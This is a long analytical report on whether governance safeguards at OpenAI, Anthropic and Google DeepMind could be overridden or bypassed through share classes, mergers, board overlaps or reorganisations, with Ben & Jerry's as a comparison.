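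The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC "ensures safety". Yet paragraph 13 of the memorandum obliges the PBC to provide the staff and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge. The nonprofit's board has the final say if the two disagree, so it can obtain staff for the committee if needed.

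### Notice to the attorneys general

Paragraph 19 requires the nonprofit to give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control of the PBC, a change to the PBC's mission, a charter amendment that materially reduces the Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California.

The paragraph requires notice but doesn't let the attorney general refuse a proposal. To stop one he dislikes, he would have to persuade the nonprofit to drop it or ask a court to block it, probably by arguing that the nonprofit's directors were breaching their duty to the mission. The notice does give him time to prepare, and he can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. A notice that omits material facts doesn't count as filed, so OpenAI can't start the 21 days with a vague letter.

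The nonprofit would probably have to give notice before surrendering its Class N shares. Paragraph 19 doesn't mention a surrender, and a surrender needn't involve a charter amendment, so notice would be required only if the surrender counted as "a change of control of the PBC", a term the memorandum doesn't define. The natural reading is that it would count, since the Foundation would lose the power to choose the board. OpenAI could object that nobody new had gained control if the votes passed to thousands of shareholders, or that the nonprofit would be acting on its own rather than "consenting to" anything. A court would probably reject these arguments, because the memorandum exists to preserve the nonprofit's control. Adding surrender to the list in paragraph 19 would have avoided the question.

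The notice clause also lacks the merger wording in paragraph 7. It covers an "amendment to the PBC Delaware charter", which, after the Warner and Trade Desk rulings, may not include a merger or a conversion. Suppose the PBC converted into a Texas corporation whose new charter weakened the Class N rights but left the Foundation in control. The Foundation would have to approve this, because paragraph 7 includes the words "or otherwise". But it could argue that it owed the attorney general no notice, because it had not consented to an amendment or a change of control, and moving the PBC's legal home to Texas would not move its headquarters.

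Delaware's terms are similar to California's. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's summary, the Foundation keeps the sole power to appoint directors and can also remove them, the safety committee can halt releases, and the attorney general gets advance notice of significant governance changes. Not For Private Gain's comparison shows that Delaware's notice period is also 21 days, but that its terms omit the headquarters clause. The Delaware terms are part of Attorney General Jennings's statement that she would not object to the deal, while California's are in a signed agreement with Attorney General Bonta that names a San Francisco court for disputes and ends only if both sides consent in writing.

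Having two enforcers helps because OpenAI would have to satisfy both. Under Delaware law, Jennings also represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are all of humanity. But the California memorandum names only the nonprofit and the attorney general as parties. If the Foundation gave up control of the PBC, it would still be bound by its promises but might no longer be able to make the PBC keep them.

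### Can other shareholders remove directors?

According to Not For Private Gain, the PBC's certificate of incorporation also lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote. Shareholders other than the Foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

Suppose that all common stock votes and that the Foundation uses its 26% to oppose a removal. The other shareholders hold 74% of the votes and need 66.7%, so about 90% of their votes must be in favour:

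0.667 ÷ (1 − 0.26) = 0.90

If new share issues reduced the Foundation's stake to 15%, removing a director against its wishes would require about 78% of the other shareholders' votes. The Foundation would need more than a third of all votes to block a removal alone, and it doesn't have that many. But with the stakes of October 2025, nobody could remove a director against the Foundation's wishes without Microsoft's support, because the remaining shareholders together held 47%.

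A fall from 26% to 15% would require OpenAI to issue about 73 new shares for every 100 that already exist. The $20 billion it was trying to raise in December 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, would add fewer than two per 100. Large acquisitions paid for in Class B shares could have a greater effect, and paragraph 7 exempts those share issues from approval.

It isn't certain that all common stock carries a vote. Not For Private Gain's summary of the certificate refers only to "shareholders". The Class B exception in paragraph 7 would be unnecessary if Class B shares had no vote on directors. That vote may concern removal, since the Foundation alone appoints directors. Donovan's *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation* lists 17.9 billion authorised common shares and 5.5 billion preferred, but doesn't explain who can vote. If the Foundation's ordinary shares had no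 vote on removal, two-thirds of the other shareholders' votes would be enough to remove directors.

Shareholders could vote to remove three of the PBC's nine directors in a year, but the Foundation would appoint all three replacements. Investors could use this power to punish a director who had blocked a profitable release, and the threat of removal might influence the others. But they could not take control of the board without the Foundation's cooperation.

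### Two boards with mostly the same directors

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the PBC's board. When the PBC asks the Foundation for one of the six approvals, most of the people who decide have already considered the question as PBC directors.

OpenAI says the boards overlap because separate boards would fragment its governance. Critics think the overlap makes the Foundation's control nominal. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called that control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, the Foundation's directors largely defer to Sam Altman, the chief executive. Kolter's testimony about the two delays is evidence against the view that the control is wholly illusory, though Kolter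 is one of the two directors who don't sit on both boards.

The directors who sit on both boards also have business ties. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment one year after the restructuring, lists a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, own shares. Taylor runs a company that partners with OpenAI. The two directors who joined both boards in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are OpenAI customers. The memorandum requires a majority of the PBC's directors to be independent but lets the PBC's board decide who qualifies.

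The attorneys general secured a small reduction in the overlap. In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led alignment research at OpenAI, to its board and safety committee. He attends the PBC's board meetings without a vote. Christiano is unlikely to be lenient with the company. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

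His appointment clearly meets Delaware's requirement that, within a year, two Foundation directors not sit on the PBC's board. California's wording is less clear, calling for "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter to serve only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI had written that a second director would "transition" to that role, which suggests that an existing director should have left the PBC's board. But "current" could also mean anyone in office at the deadline, and even the critical report card accepts that OpenAI met the minimum.

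A bylaw that OpenAI adopted in October 2025 makes it harder to dismiss Altman. Under the old structure, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board could fire the chief executive. Columbia law professor David Schizer testified that it now takes two-thirds of the PBC's non-employee directors, according to Shopifreaks. Altman is the only employee among the nine directors, so dismissing him would take six of the other eight votes.

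The Foundation can get around this rule if its board still acts by simple majority. Six of its eleven directors could replace the PBC directors who were protecting Altman, and the new PBC board could then dismiss him. Kolter and Christiano would need four allies among the other nine. That is fewer than the six votes needed on the PBC's board, but replacing PBC directors would be a far more public fight, and the directors who tried to remove Altman in 2023 lost a simpler one. Verfassungsblog (2026), a legal commentary site, cites that episode as proof that governance structures can only partly restrain the profit motive.

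### Musk v. Altman

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, had accused the company, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, of betraying a shared plan to keep it a nonprofit. His case could have undone parts of the restructuring. He had first asked for more than $100 billion from OpenAI. Shortly before the trial, he instead asked the court to remove Altman from the nonprofit's board and both Altman and Brockman as officers of the company, and to hold OpenAI and any successor permanently to its founding promises. OpenAI (2026) called the new demands legally improper and accused Musk of trying to inject chaos into the case.

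An order that bound successors would have been a strong safeguard against reorganisations, because a new parent or a merged company could not have escaped it. The court never reached the question of whether to issue one. After a three-week trial in Oakland, the jury took less than two hours in May 2026 to find that Musk had sued too late, so it didn't decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

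The result leaves enforcement mostly to the two attorneys general, who don't depend on Musk's claims. They have shown some willingness to act. The *OpenAI Report Card* noted that California's attorney general opened an investigation into the Hugging Face incident.

### What would a stock listing change?

OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, according to NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026). Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff in August that the company would list in 2027 or sooner (Dina, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, 2026). Brockman said in November that OpenAI expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026). By 1 December, the company planned to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*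 (2026).

Selling shares to the public would not in itself take control from the Foundation, which would still appoint every director through its Class N shares, however many ordinary shares OpenAI sold. The Foundation's stake would not be severely diluted either. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its listing. If OpenAI raised the same amount at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, the Foundation's 26% stake would fall to about 24%.

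A listing could even make directors harder to remove, because many small shareholders never vote. If the certificate requires two-thirds of all shares, rather than two-thirds of those voted, every unvoted share counts against removal. The 90% of non-Foundation shares needed to remove a director would then be almost impossible to gather.

The risk to the Foundation's control is the new charter that companies usually adopt when they list. Banks and large investors may want the Foundation's powers to expire after some years, or to lapse if its stake falls below a certain level. Either change would need the Foundation's approval and 21 days' notice to the attorneys general, because it would materially reduce the Class N rights. The attorneys general could object, but the Foundation's board would decide. Nine of its eleven directors would also be responsible for the success of the listing.

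OpenAI's finances could make such demands harder to refuse. It cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion after investors showed less interest than expected. It also missed its internal revenue targets for the last quarter of 2026, according to US press reports cited by NTV. Brockman told staff that most projects should aim to produce results within about six months. In these conditions, a safety committee that delays a model costs the company more than it would have a year earlier.

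Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm in its first annual report on its mission that the Class N powers and the committee's contract would survive a listing. The memorandum requires a report at least once a year, so the first was due around the end of October 2026, but OpenAI does not appear to have published it by early December. OpenAI's prospectus will have to include the post-listing charter and bylaws. These will show which shares can vote to remove a director and whether the Class N powers expire. Investors and the attorneys general can then compare these documents with the October 2025 commitments before the shares go on sale.

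## Can Anthropic's trust be overridden or bypassed?

OpenAI's special shares are most likely to disappear if the Foundation's own board gives them up. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is instead at risk from other people, who have had some power to change it without its consent since it began in 2023. The November 2026 stock listing also gave seven of Anthropic's founders a majority of the ordinary votes.

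### Who votes on what

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) divides the company's common stock into five classes.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and staff | One per share on general matters | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |
| F | Founder LLC, with a single share | 50.1% of the total on general matters | None |
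| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| T | The trust, with a single share | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |

The Class A shares began trading on 19 November, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which draws on the final prospectus. The founders set up Founder LLC to hold the Class F share. Its first members are Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; its president, his sister Daniela Amodei; and five others. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that Benjamin Mann, whom the prospectus describes as "often referred to as a co-founder", is not one of them.

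### How 50.1% stays at 50.1%

Class F has no fixed number of votes. Whenever shareholders vote, the charter gives it enough to make up 50.1% of the total. If all other shares have V votes, Class F has V × 50.1/49.9, or about 1.004 × V. Issuing more of the other shares therefore doesn't dilute Class F's vote, though it can dilute the ten-vote shares that founders of listed companies usually hold, as Elon Musk does at SpaceX.

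The founders' reported holdings imply about 7.5 billion Class A shares after the listing, so Class F would have about 7.53 billion votes. If Anthropic issued another billion Class A shares, Class F would have about 8.53 billion votes.

Each of Founder LLC's seven members has one vote on how to use the share, and a majority decides, so any four can direct it. If there is no majority, perhaps because someone abstains, the Class F votes generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. According to Libnanews, some decisions need more than a majority of the members.

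The founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, or 3.2% of the class. Because Class A as a whole has 49.9% of the votes, each founder's own shares carry 1.6% of the total, the figure Financial Express took from the prospectus. If all seven vote together, they have:

50.1% + (7 × 1.6%) = 61.3%

The seven founders don't have to vote together. Four who outvoted the other three would have 50.1% through the LLC and 6.4% through their own shares, for a total of 56.5%.

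Before the listing, the seven co-founders had only about a quarter of the Class A stock. Each sold almost 3.4 million shares in the listing, but they ended up with far more votes. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking other shareholders to approve the change.

The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but this will hardly affect their control. If the recipients voted independently, the founders' own shares would carry about 2% of the votes instead of 11%, and the seven founders would still have 52% of the votes in total. Lichtenberg (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and keep a say over Class F.

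### What the founders can decide without the trust

Founder LLC can elect every director the trust does not choose. It can also block a merger, a charter amendment or an exit from PBC status, because each requires a majority of the outstanding votes. The founders' own shares add little to this power, except where the charter requires a supermajority. To reach two-thirds, the seven founders would need about 14% of the remaining votes.

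A hostile buyer can't outvote the Class F shares. Buying every Class A share would give it 49.9% of the general votes and no say over the trust's seats. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the structure could make an unwanted merger or tender offer more difficult, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

The founders can't complete a merger or a charter amendment by themselves, because the board has to approve it first and the trust elects most of the board. This is the trust's main protection, and it works only if the trust fills its board seats.

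*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, explained that the board had seven seats, of which the trust chose four. Jay Kreps left one of those four in May 2026, and the trust had not filled it by October. The six remaining directors were three in the trust's seats, the two Amodeis, and Yasmin Razavi, whom the preferred shareholders had elected. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. The Amodeis and Razavi could therefore have carried a decision against all three of the trust's directors.

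Financial Express's list of directors' shareholdings, taken from the prospectus, includes the same three people in the trust's seats and no fourth, which suggests that the vacancy lasted until the listing. If the listing charter kept the casting vote, the trust has a majority of the seats but not of the votes cast. The trust can fix this at any time by electing someone to the vacant seat.

### Who can override the trust?

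Morley and colleagues, the lawyers who helped design the trust, wrote in 2023 that a supermajority of stockholders could amend it. They called this a failsafe to protect stockholders against the trustees. They wrote that the required supermajority would grow over time, because Anthropic would need to be more firmly committed to the arrangement as its technology became more powerful.

The voting thresholds became public later, when Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked AI companies' safety commitments, got Anthropic's charter from the state of Delaware. His post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, described them as the only new information of moderate importance. The highest threshold required both 85% of the stockholders' votes and 75% of the board.

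The board requirement may have been the stronger protection. On a board of seven, 75% means six directors, so at least three of the four directors elected by the trust would have to agree to weaken the trust. But the trust gained its seats gradually, and the requirement protected it much less before it had elected a majority. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* set out a plan for it to do so within four years.

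Fortune (2026) reported in June on a paper that describes Anthropic's structure as preferable to OpenAI's but notes that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust. Fortune called this power a "kill switch".

The charter that loops read in October had no provision for overriding the trust. One clause allowed the trust's Class T share to become ordinary stock, but only with the trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes of shares. loops inferred that any override must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. That was a reasonable guess, because the trust's designers had said an override existed. But loops also expected Anthropic to amend the charter again just before the listing, so the October version is weak evidence about the current rules.

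The best evidence about the current override comes from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who read through Anthropic's prospectus. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. That would explain why Anthropic created Class E stock, which has no economic value and votes only on limited matters. If the trust is one of those matters, the power to override it has passed from investors in general to the founders and employees.

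In his takeaway, Mowshowitz doesn't give a percentage or explain how the Class F votes count. They might be added to everyone else's, or Founder LLC and the employees might each have to consent separately. The difference is large, as the old 85% threshold shows. The last row of this table assumes about 17 billion shares in total, because Lichtenberg reports that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company.

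| Votes that count towards 85% | The seven founders' share | Support they need from everyone else | Could everyone else reach 85% without them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes A and F | 61% | 61% of the other votes | No, they have 39% |
| Class A only | 22% | 81% of the other votes | No, they have 78% |
| Classes A and N, with one vote per share | 10% | 83% of the other votes | Yes, they have 90% |

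If Class F shares count toward the threshold, investors have lost the kill switch that Fortune described, and the founders can use it with a fairly ordinary majority of the other votes. If only Class A shares count, investors would need the support of at least three founders. Investors could act alone only if shares held by partners such as Amazon and Google also counted.

Separate consents would make the override easier still. Four founders could direct Class F, and a majority of the employees' votes might then be enough. Employees could refuse, and they may care more about safety than outside investors do. But their vote is a weak check on a popular founder, because they work for the founders. In 2023, a staff revolt at OpenAI helped a chief executive defeat the board that had dismissed him.

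### Could a merger remove the trust's share?

A merger agreement can cancel or convert special shares, as happened to Warner's preferred shareholders. The prospectus states that Class T has no vote on matters "submitted to stockholders generally", which would ordinarily include a merger. The October charter required the trust's consent before its share could be converted, but after the Warner ruling a court might not apply that requirement to a conversion carried out through a merger. Giving the trust a veto over mergers would remove the doubt, but neither loops nor Libnanews mentions one.

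In an ordinary merger, the trust therefore depends on its directors to refuse the deal. They would be well placed to do so if the founders wanted to merge Anthropic into a company of their own, because Dario Amodei would have a conflict of interest and so would have no casting vote under the October charter.

A new holding company created through Delaware's shortcut would be less of a threat, because the trust would get the same Class T share in the new parent.

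The founders could instead offer shareholders a direct swap, like the one that left D's trust with rights only in a subsidiary. If the new parent then held the Class F share and 90% of Class A, it might absorb Anthropic through a short-form merger, as long as Class T had no vote on mergers.

This route is possible in theory but hard to carry out at a listed company. The founders have 22% of Class A, so owners of another 68% would have to accept the offer. Founder LLC would also have to be free to transfer its share. The trust would probably learn of the offer in advance, because the October charter entitled it to notice before a majority of the shares changed hands.

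### Could the founders move the work elsewhere?

Developer D's founder got around a trust by building the next model in a sister company. Anthropic has no parent company, so it can't have a sister company until someone puts a parent above it. An ordinary subsidiary wouldn't let Anthropic's founders get around its trust, because Anthropic's board would control the subsidiary and the trust elects most of that board.

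The founders could start a separate company, but Anthropic's public shareholders, unlike H's, would then lose money. Investors who had just bought shares would have strong reason to sue if Anthropic's executives took the next model for themselves.

The work would also be difficult to move. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. The contracts belong to Anthropic, so a rival company would need to take over some of them or find a similar amount of computing power elsewhere. Either would be hard to hide from the trust's directors.

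Another notice requirement comes closest to covering this route. According to loops, Anthropic had to tell the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model. The notice gives the trust time to replace directors who support the transfer. But the trust can't veto the transfer, and the requirement might not cover a licence or a model that another company trained from scratch.

### What happens as founders leave?

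Control of Class F can become more concentrated even if no shares are transferred. Each continuing founder has one vote in Founder LLC, so fewer votes are needed for a majority as members leave.

| Members left | Votes needed to direct Class F |
|---|---|
| 7 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 |

Two people could therefore end up directing 50.1% of Anthropic's general votes. A change-of-control clause would probably not be triggered, because Founder LLC would still hold those votes and neither person could direct them alone.

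The charter sets a minimum of three eligible founders. If fewer remain for 90 consecutive days, a further 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic redeems Class F for no payment. The whole process takes 540 days, about 18 months. If Class F keeps its votes until it is redeemed, as the order of events suggests, a single remaining founder could direct it for much of that time.

The prospectus describes the seven as the LLC's members "initially", which leaves open whether others could join. Since the limit is based on the number of eligible founders, adding an outsider probably wouldn't prevent Class F from ending, but it could change who had the majority inside the LLC. The rule on new members would be in the LLC's agreement, which the founders planned to sign shortly before the listing.

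This means fewer people would have to agree before the founders tried to override the trust, though it doesn't give the founders any of the trust's seats.

### Can Amazon and Google sell votes they don't have?

Class N shares have no general voting rights, but they generally become Class A shares when their owner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. A competitor gained a majority of Developer D's votes by buying such shares.

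That can't happen at Anthropic while Class F exists, because Class F's votes grow along with Class A. Amazon has agreed to cap its stake at 12%, according to Rijo. If it held that much and sold everything to one buyer, the buyer would have about 2 billion Class A shares, or 21% of the class, based on the estimate of 17 billion shares. The buyer would then hold nearly 11% of all general votes and have no say over the trust's seats.

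The new votes would dilute the other Class A holders, including the founders. More than nine billion shares appear to be outside Class A, mostly Class N and perhaps some staff awards. If they all became Class A, the founders' own shares would carry about 5% of the votes instead of 11%, and the seven together would have 55%.

Amazon can't gain votes by moving its shares to a subsidiary, because the buyer must be unaffiliated.

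Class N sales would matter more in two situations. If the founders were deadlocked, Class F would follow the Class A votes, so a large new Class A holder could change the result. Once Class F no longer existed, Class A would decide every general matter.

Business partners can still have influence without votes. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. A delay to an important model could put that money at risk, regardless of who elects the directors.

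### If one of the special shares ends

The end of Class F would strengthen the trust. Anthropic would redeem Class E at the same time, also without payment, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. If the founders and employees hold the override, they would then lose the shares they would use to exercise it. The trust would keep its majority of the board, and Class A holders would elect the rest. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point.

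The board would also divide into three groups with three-year terms, according to KSL. Only about a third of the directors would face election each year, so a buyer with most of the Class A votes couldn't replace all the shareholders' directors at one meeting.

The end of Class T would be far more serious. Class T has no expiry date, but the prospectus allows that it could end or pass to someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission. Directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, but the MPower case showed how hard such a duty is to enforce.

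If the trust's seats went to the general vote while Class F still existed, Founder LLC would elect the entire board, so four people could choose every director. Those directors could approve the mergers and charter amendments that the trust's majority can now stop. The founders therefore have the most to gain from an override, and it seems to require their consent.

### Is the trust powerless?

In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Stein-Perlman raised the possibility that the trust could be overridden. The trust could elect directors, but stockholders could change its powers without its consent, and Anthropic had not disclosed how many stockholders would have to agree. If a few large investors were enough, the trustees could act only as long as those investors approved.

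He was also puzzled by who could enforce the trust. Morley and colleagues had written that the company could, as could groups of stockholders who had held enough equity for long enough. Their list includes no members of the public, even though the trust exists partly to balance the public's interest against the financial interest that these people have in Anthropic.

The designers saw the override as necessary protection for investors in case the trust, which answered to no voters and chose its own successors, behaved badly. They presented the arrangement as a modest experiment. If investors are to have an override at all, a threshold that rises as the technology becomes more powerful is a sensible compromise.

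Stein-Perlman found nothing alarming in the earlier charter, which he counted as slightly good news, but he thought all his concerns still stood in some form. An 85% threshold addresses the worry about a few large investors, but it does little to address the worry about the founders, who are now the more important group.

The trust has also filled nearly half of the board, electing Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft. This shows that the trust has some power. But electing respected executives is easy when nobody objects, so these elections don't show whether the trust would succeed if it tried to replace directors to stop a release that the founders wanted.

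It is also uncertain whether the trustees would try. In October 2026 they were the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, and a fifth position was vacant. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees' backgrounds support this view, though national security experience is relevant to some of the worst risks, and trustees can take advice. Both members of the board's safety and risk committee, Narasimhan and Liddell, hold seats that the trust fills, so any early sign that the trust's choices affect safety decisions will probably come from them.

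## What happens to promises made to a subsidiary when its parent reorganises?

The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust hold special shares, but no outsider appears to hold anything similar in Google DeepMind. Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in 2014, and the same group has controlled it ever since, so a change-of-control clause would never have applied. Outsiders instead had assurances about an ethics board, patient data and DeepMind's autonomy.

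The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's is a useful comparison because its parent made its promises in a contract. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed that an independent board would look after Ben & Jerry's social mission. Members of that board have since sued the brand's owners twice.

### DeepMind's ethics board

Google paid $600 million for DeepMind, according to *DeepMind and Google*, a report in The Economist. As part of the deal, Google promised to set up an ethics board to oversee how it used the technology. The Verge noted that the board's membership and remit had never been clear, and cited a 2019 Economist report that the board owned any AGI DeepMind might create.

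DeepMind refused for years to name the board's members. In January 2016 The Guardian asked Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, whether he would make anything about the board public. He said it had convened, but was internal and discussed confidential matters.

If the promise was a term of the sale, the sellers could probably have enforced it, but they had little reason to. Early investors had made a return of about 5,000%, and the founders now worked for Google. Other people weren't party to the sale, and they can't even tell whether Google kept the promise without seeing the text.

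### Patient data and the review panel

DeepMind began working with London hospitals in 2015 and processed the records of 1.6 million patients. The UK's data regulator found in 2017 that the arrangement was illegal because patients did not know about it (The Verge, 2017). DeepMind said it had underestimated how complex the rules were.

The company gave two kinds of reassurance about this work. Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder, said that DeepMind operated autonomously from Google and that patient data would never be "linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". In 2016, DeepMind also set up and paid for a panel of outside reviewers, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel. Its last annual report (2018) lists eight members and describes DeepMind as a separate legal entity within the Alphabet group.

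On 13 November 2018 DeepMind announced that its health unit would move to Google, which also meant the end of the panel, according to Research Professional News. DeepMind said the move would help it expand Streams, an app that alerts hospital staff to abnormal test results. *Google to reabsorb AI enterprise, DeepMind* (Fischer, 2018) reported that Google planned to turn the app into an AI assistant for doctors and nurses. According to the explanation quoted in BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data*, the panel was closed because it had been a governance structure for a UK entity and the unit was now becoming part of something global.

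That is a fair description of the company's structure, but it also shows how little protection the panel had. DeepMind had created it for one unit, and nobody outside the group is known to have had a right to keep it going when the unit moved. According to Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*, some members had already questioned their access to information, the weight of their recommendations and whether DeepMind could stay independent of Google.

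It is harder to say whether Google broke the assurance about data. Google said it would still not associate the records with its accounts, products or services, so it could keep to the wording of Suleyman's promise. But the privacy group medConfidential pointed to a 2016 BBC article reporting that DeepMind was ensuring Streams data was not shared with Google. That could hardly remain true once the people running Streams worked for Google. Julia Powles, a legal scholar who had studied the hospital deal, called Google's position "sleight of hand", according to Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App*.

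The hospitals had more power than the panel because they had contracts, which Google had to renegotiate. ITPro's *Google swallows DeepMind's health division* reported that six hospitals were involved and that only Yeovil District Hospital declined to transfer, saying it did not need Streams. The move took about ten months, according to Fierce Biotech's *DeepMind's health team makes the jump to Google* (2019). This is the only DeepMind reorganisation in which outsiders are known to have had a choice.

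### Failed talks and the merger with Google Brain

DeepMind's founders wanted a more independent legal structure and had considered one that nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. In April 2021 Hassabis told staff that the talks with Google were over, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). An ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. A DeepMind spokesperson told The Verge that there had "of course" been discussions over the years.

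Google doesn't seem to have broken a promise here, because it never agreed to the structure. But the talks cast some doubt on the strongest account of the 2014 ethics board, in which the board owned any future AGI. If it had, the founders would have had less need for a new structure to keep AGI out of one company's hands.

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. Google said it aimed to "significantly accelerate" progress (Alba and Love, 2023, *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain*). Alphabet owned both groups before and after, and Google had made no known promise to keep them apart, so nobody outside could object. Suleyman, who had once stressed DeepMind's autonomy, has since said that "in a way DeepMind was never independent", according to medConfidential.

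Informal assurances also depend on the people who gave them. Hassabis, who had vouched for the original ethics board, no longer runs Google DeepMind. He gave up the chief executive's job in August 2026 to become its chairman, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

DeepMind's history shows that when a parent gives an assurance about its own subsidiary and no outsider has a contract, the parent can reorganise without asking anyone. It doesn't show that Google misused patient data, or that a stronger ethics board would have made different decisions.

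### What Unilever agreed to in 2000

Unilever's offer valued Ben & Jerry's at $326 million, and both companies pledged that the brand's activism would continue, as Clark (2000) reported in *Unilever's Ben & Jerry's Buyout Keeps Activism Intact*. The merger agreement became an exhibit in a later lawsuit, attached to *Declaration of Ben Cohen* (Cohen, 2022), a filing by one of the brand's two founders. It set up a board of eleven: seven independent directors, two chosen by a company called Meadowbrook Lane, one chosen by Unilever, and the chief executive. It divided decisions like this:

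| Decision | Who had the final say |
|---|---|
| Annual business plan | Unilever, if the parties couldn't agree |
| Hiring and dismissing the chief executive | Unilever, after consulting a committee of the board in good faith |
| Social mission | The board had "primary responsibility" |
| New products, marketing and use of the trademark | The chief executive, but the board could block anything it reasonably judged harmful to the brand's integrity |
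| Choosing independent directors | The independent directors in office |
| Removing an independent director | A majority of the independent directors |
| Finance, operations and anything not assigned to the board | Unilever |

Ben & Jerry's independent directors, like Anthropic's trust, decided who filled most of the board, but they didn't hold a special share as the trust does. Their powers came from a contract between Unilever's companies and Ben & Jerry's. Once the deal closed, Unilever owned Ben & Jerry's, so everyone who had signed the contract belonged to the same group.

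The drafters had dealt with this problem for some of the promises by naming two people, Henry Morgan and Jeffrey Furman, who could jointly enforce them. These promises covered job cuts, a living wage, operations in Vermont and a $5 million fund for socially minded businesses, and some of them expired after two or five years. Unilever had to pay the two men's reasonable legal costs if they sued in good faith. The board's authority over the social mission had no end date, but the agreement did not let Morgan and Furman enforce it or name anyone else who could.

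Unilever's chief counsel at the time later described the board as permanent. It wasn't, he said, as if Unilever could "run out the clock".

### The sale in Israel

In July 2020 Ben & Jerry's board resolved to end sales in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. The company acted on the resolution a year later, and in June 2022 Unilever sold Ben & Jerry's business interests in Israel, according to Legal Newsline. The independent directors sued the next month, for themselves and in Ben & Jerry's name, because Unilever had sold without their consent. Both sides could cite the merger agreement, which let the board block some uses of the trademark but made Unilever responsible for finance and operations.

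The parties settled in December 2022, so no court decided the question. The settlement's terms appear in the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), which gives one side's account of the dispute. Unilever promised to respect the board's authority and to pay $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups that the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose. An amendment added $2 million a year, for at least ten years, for Canaan Fair Trade, which supports Palestinian farmers.

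The terms described in the brief did not reverse the sale. But the independent directors were parties to the settlement, which they had not been in 2000.

### The spin-off and the loss of the board

In a second lawsuit, filed in November 2024, the directors accused Unilever of blocking statements about Gaza. They later added claims that it had suppressed criticism of Donald Trump and forced out a chief executive who worked with them. Unilever denied the censorship and said the executive had resigned voluntarily.

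Meanwhile, Unilever was preparing to list its ice cream business separately. According to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation brief, a Unilever executive warned Ben & Jerry's chief executive in February 2025 that the behaviour of the brand's board would make the listing more difficult. The business became The Magnum Ice Cream Company on 6 December 2025, and Unilever kept 19.9% of it. Magnum had told investors that the spin-off would not change how Ben & Jerry's was governed.

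Within ten days Magnum had adopted new eligibility rules for directors, including a nine-year term limit that counted years already served and a new code of conduct that directors had to accept. The limit ended the terms of three directors, including Mittal. By late January six of the eight board members had left, and the two who remained had links to Magnum or Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

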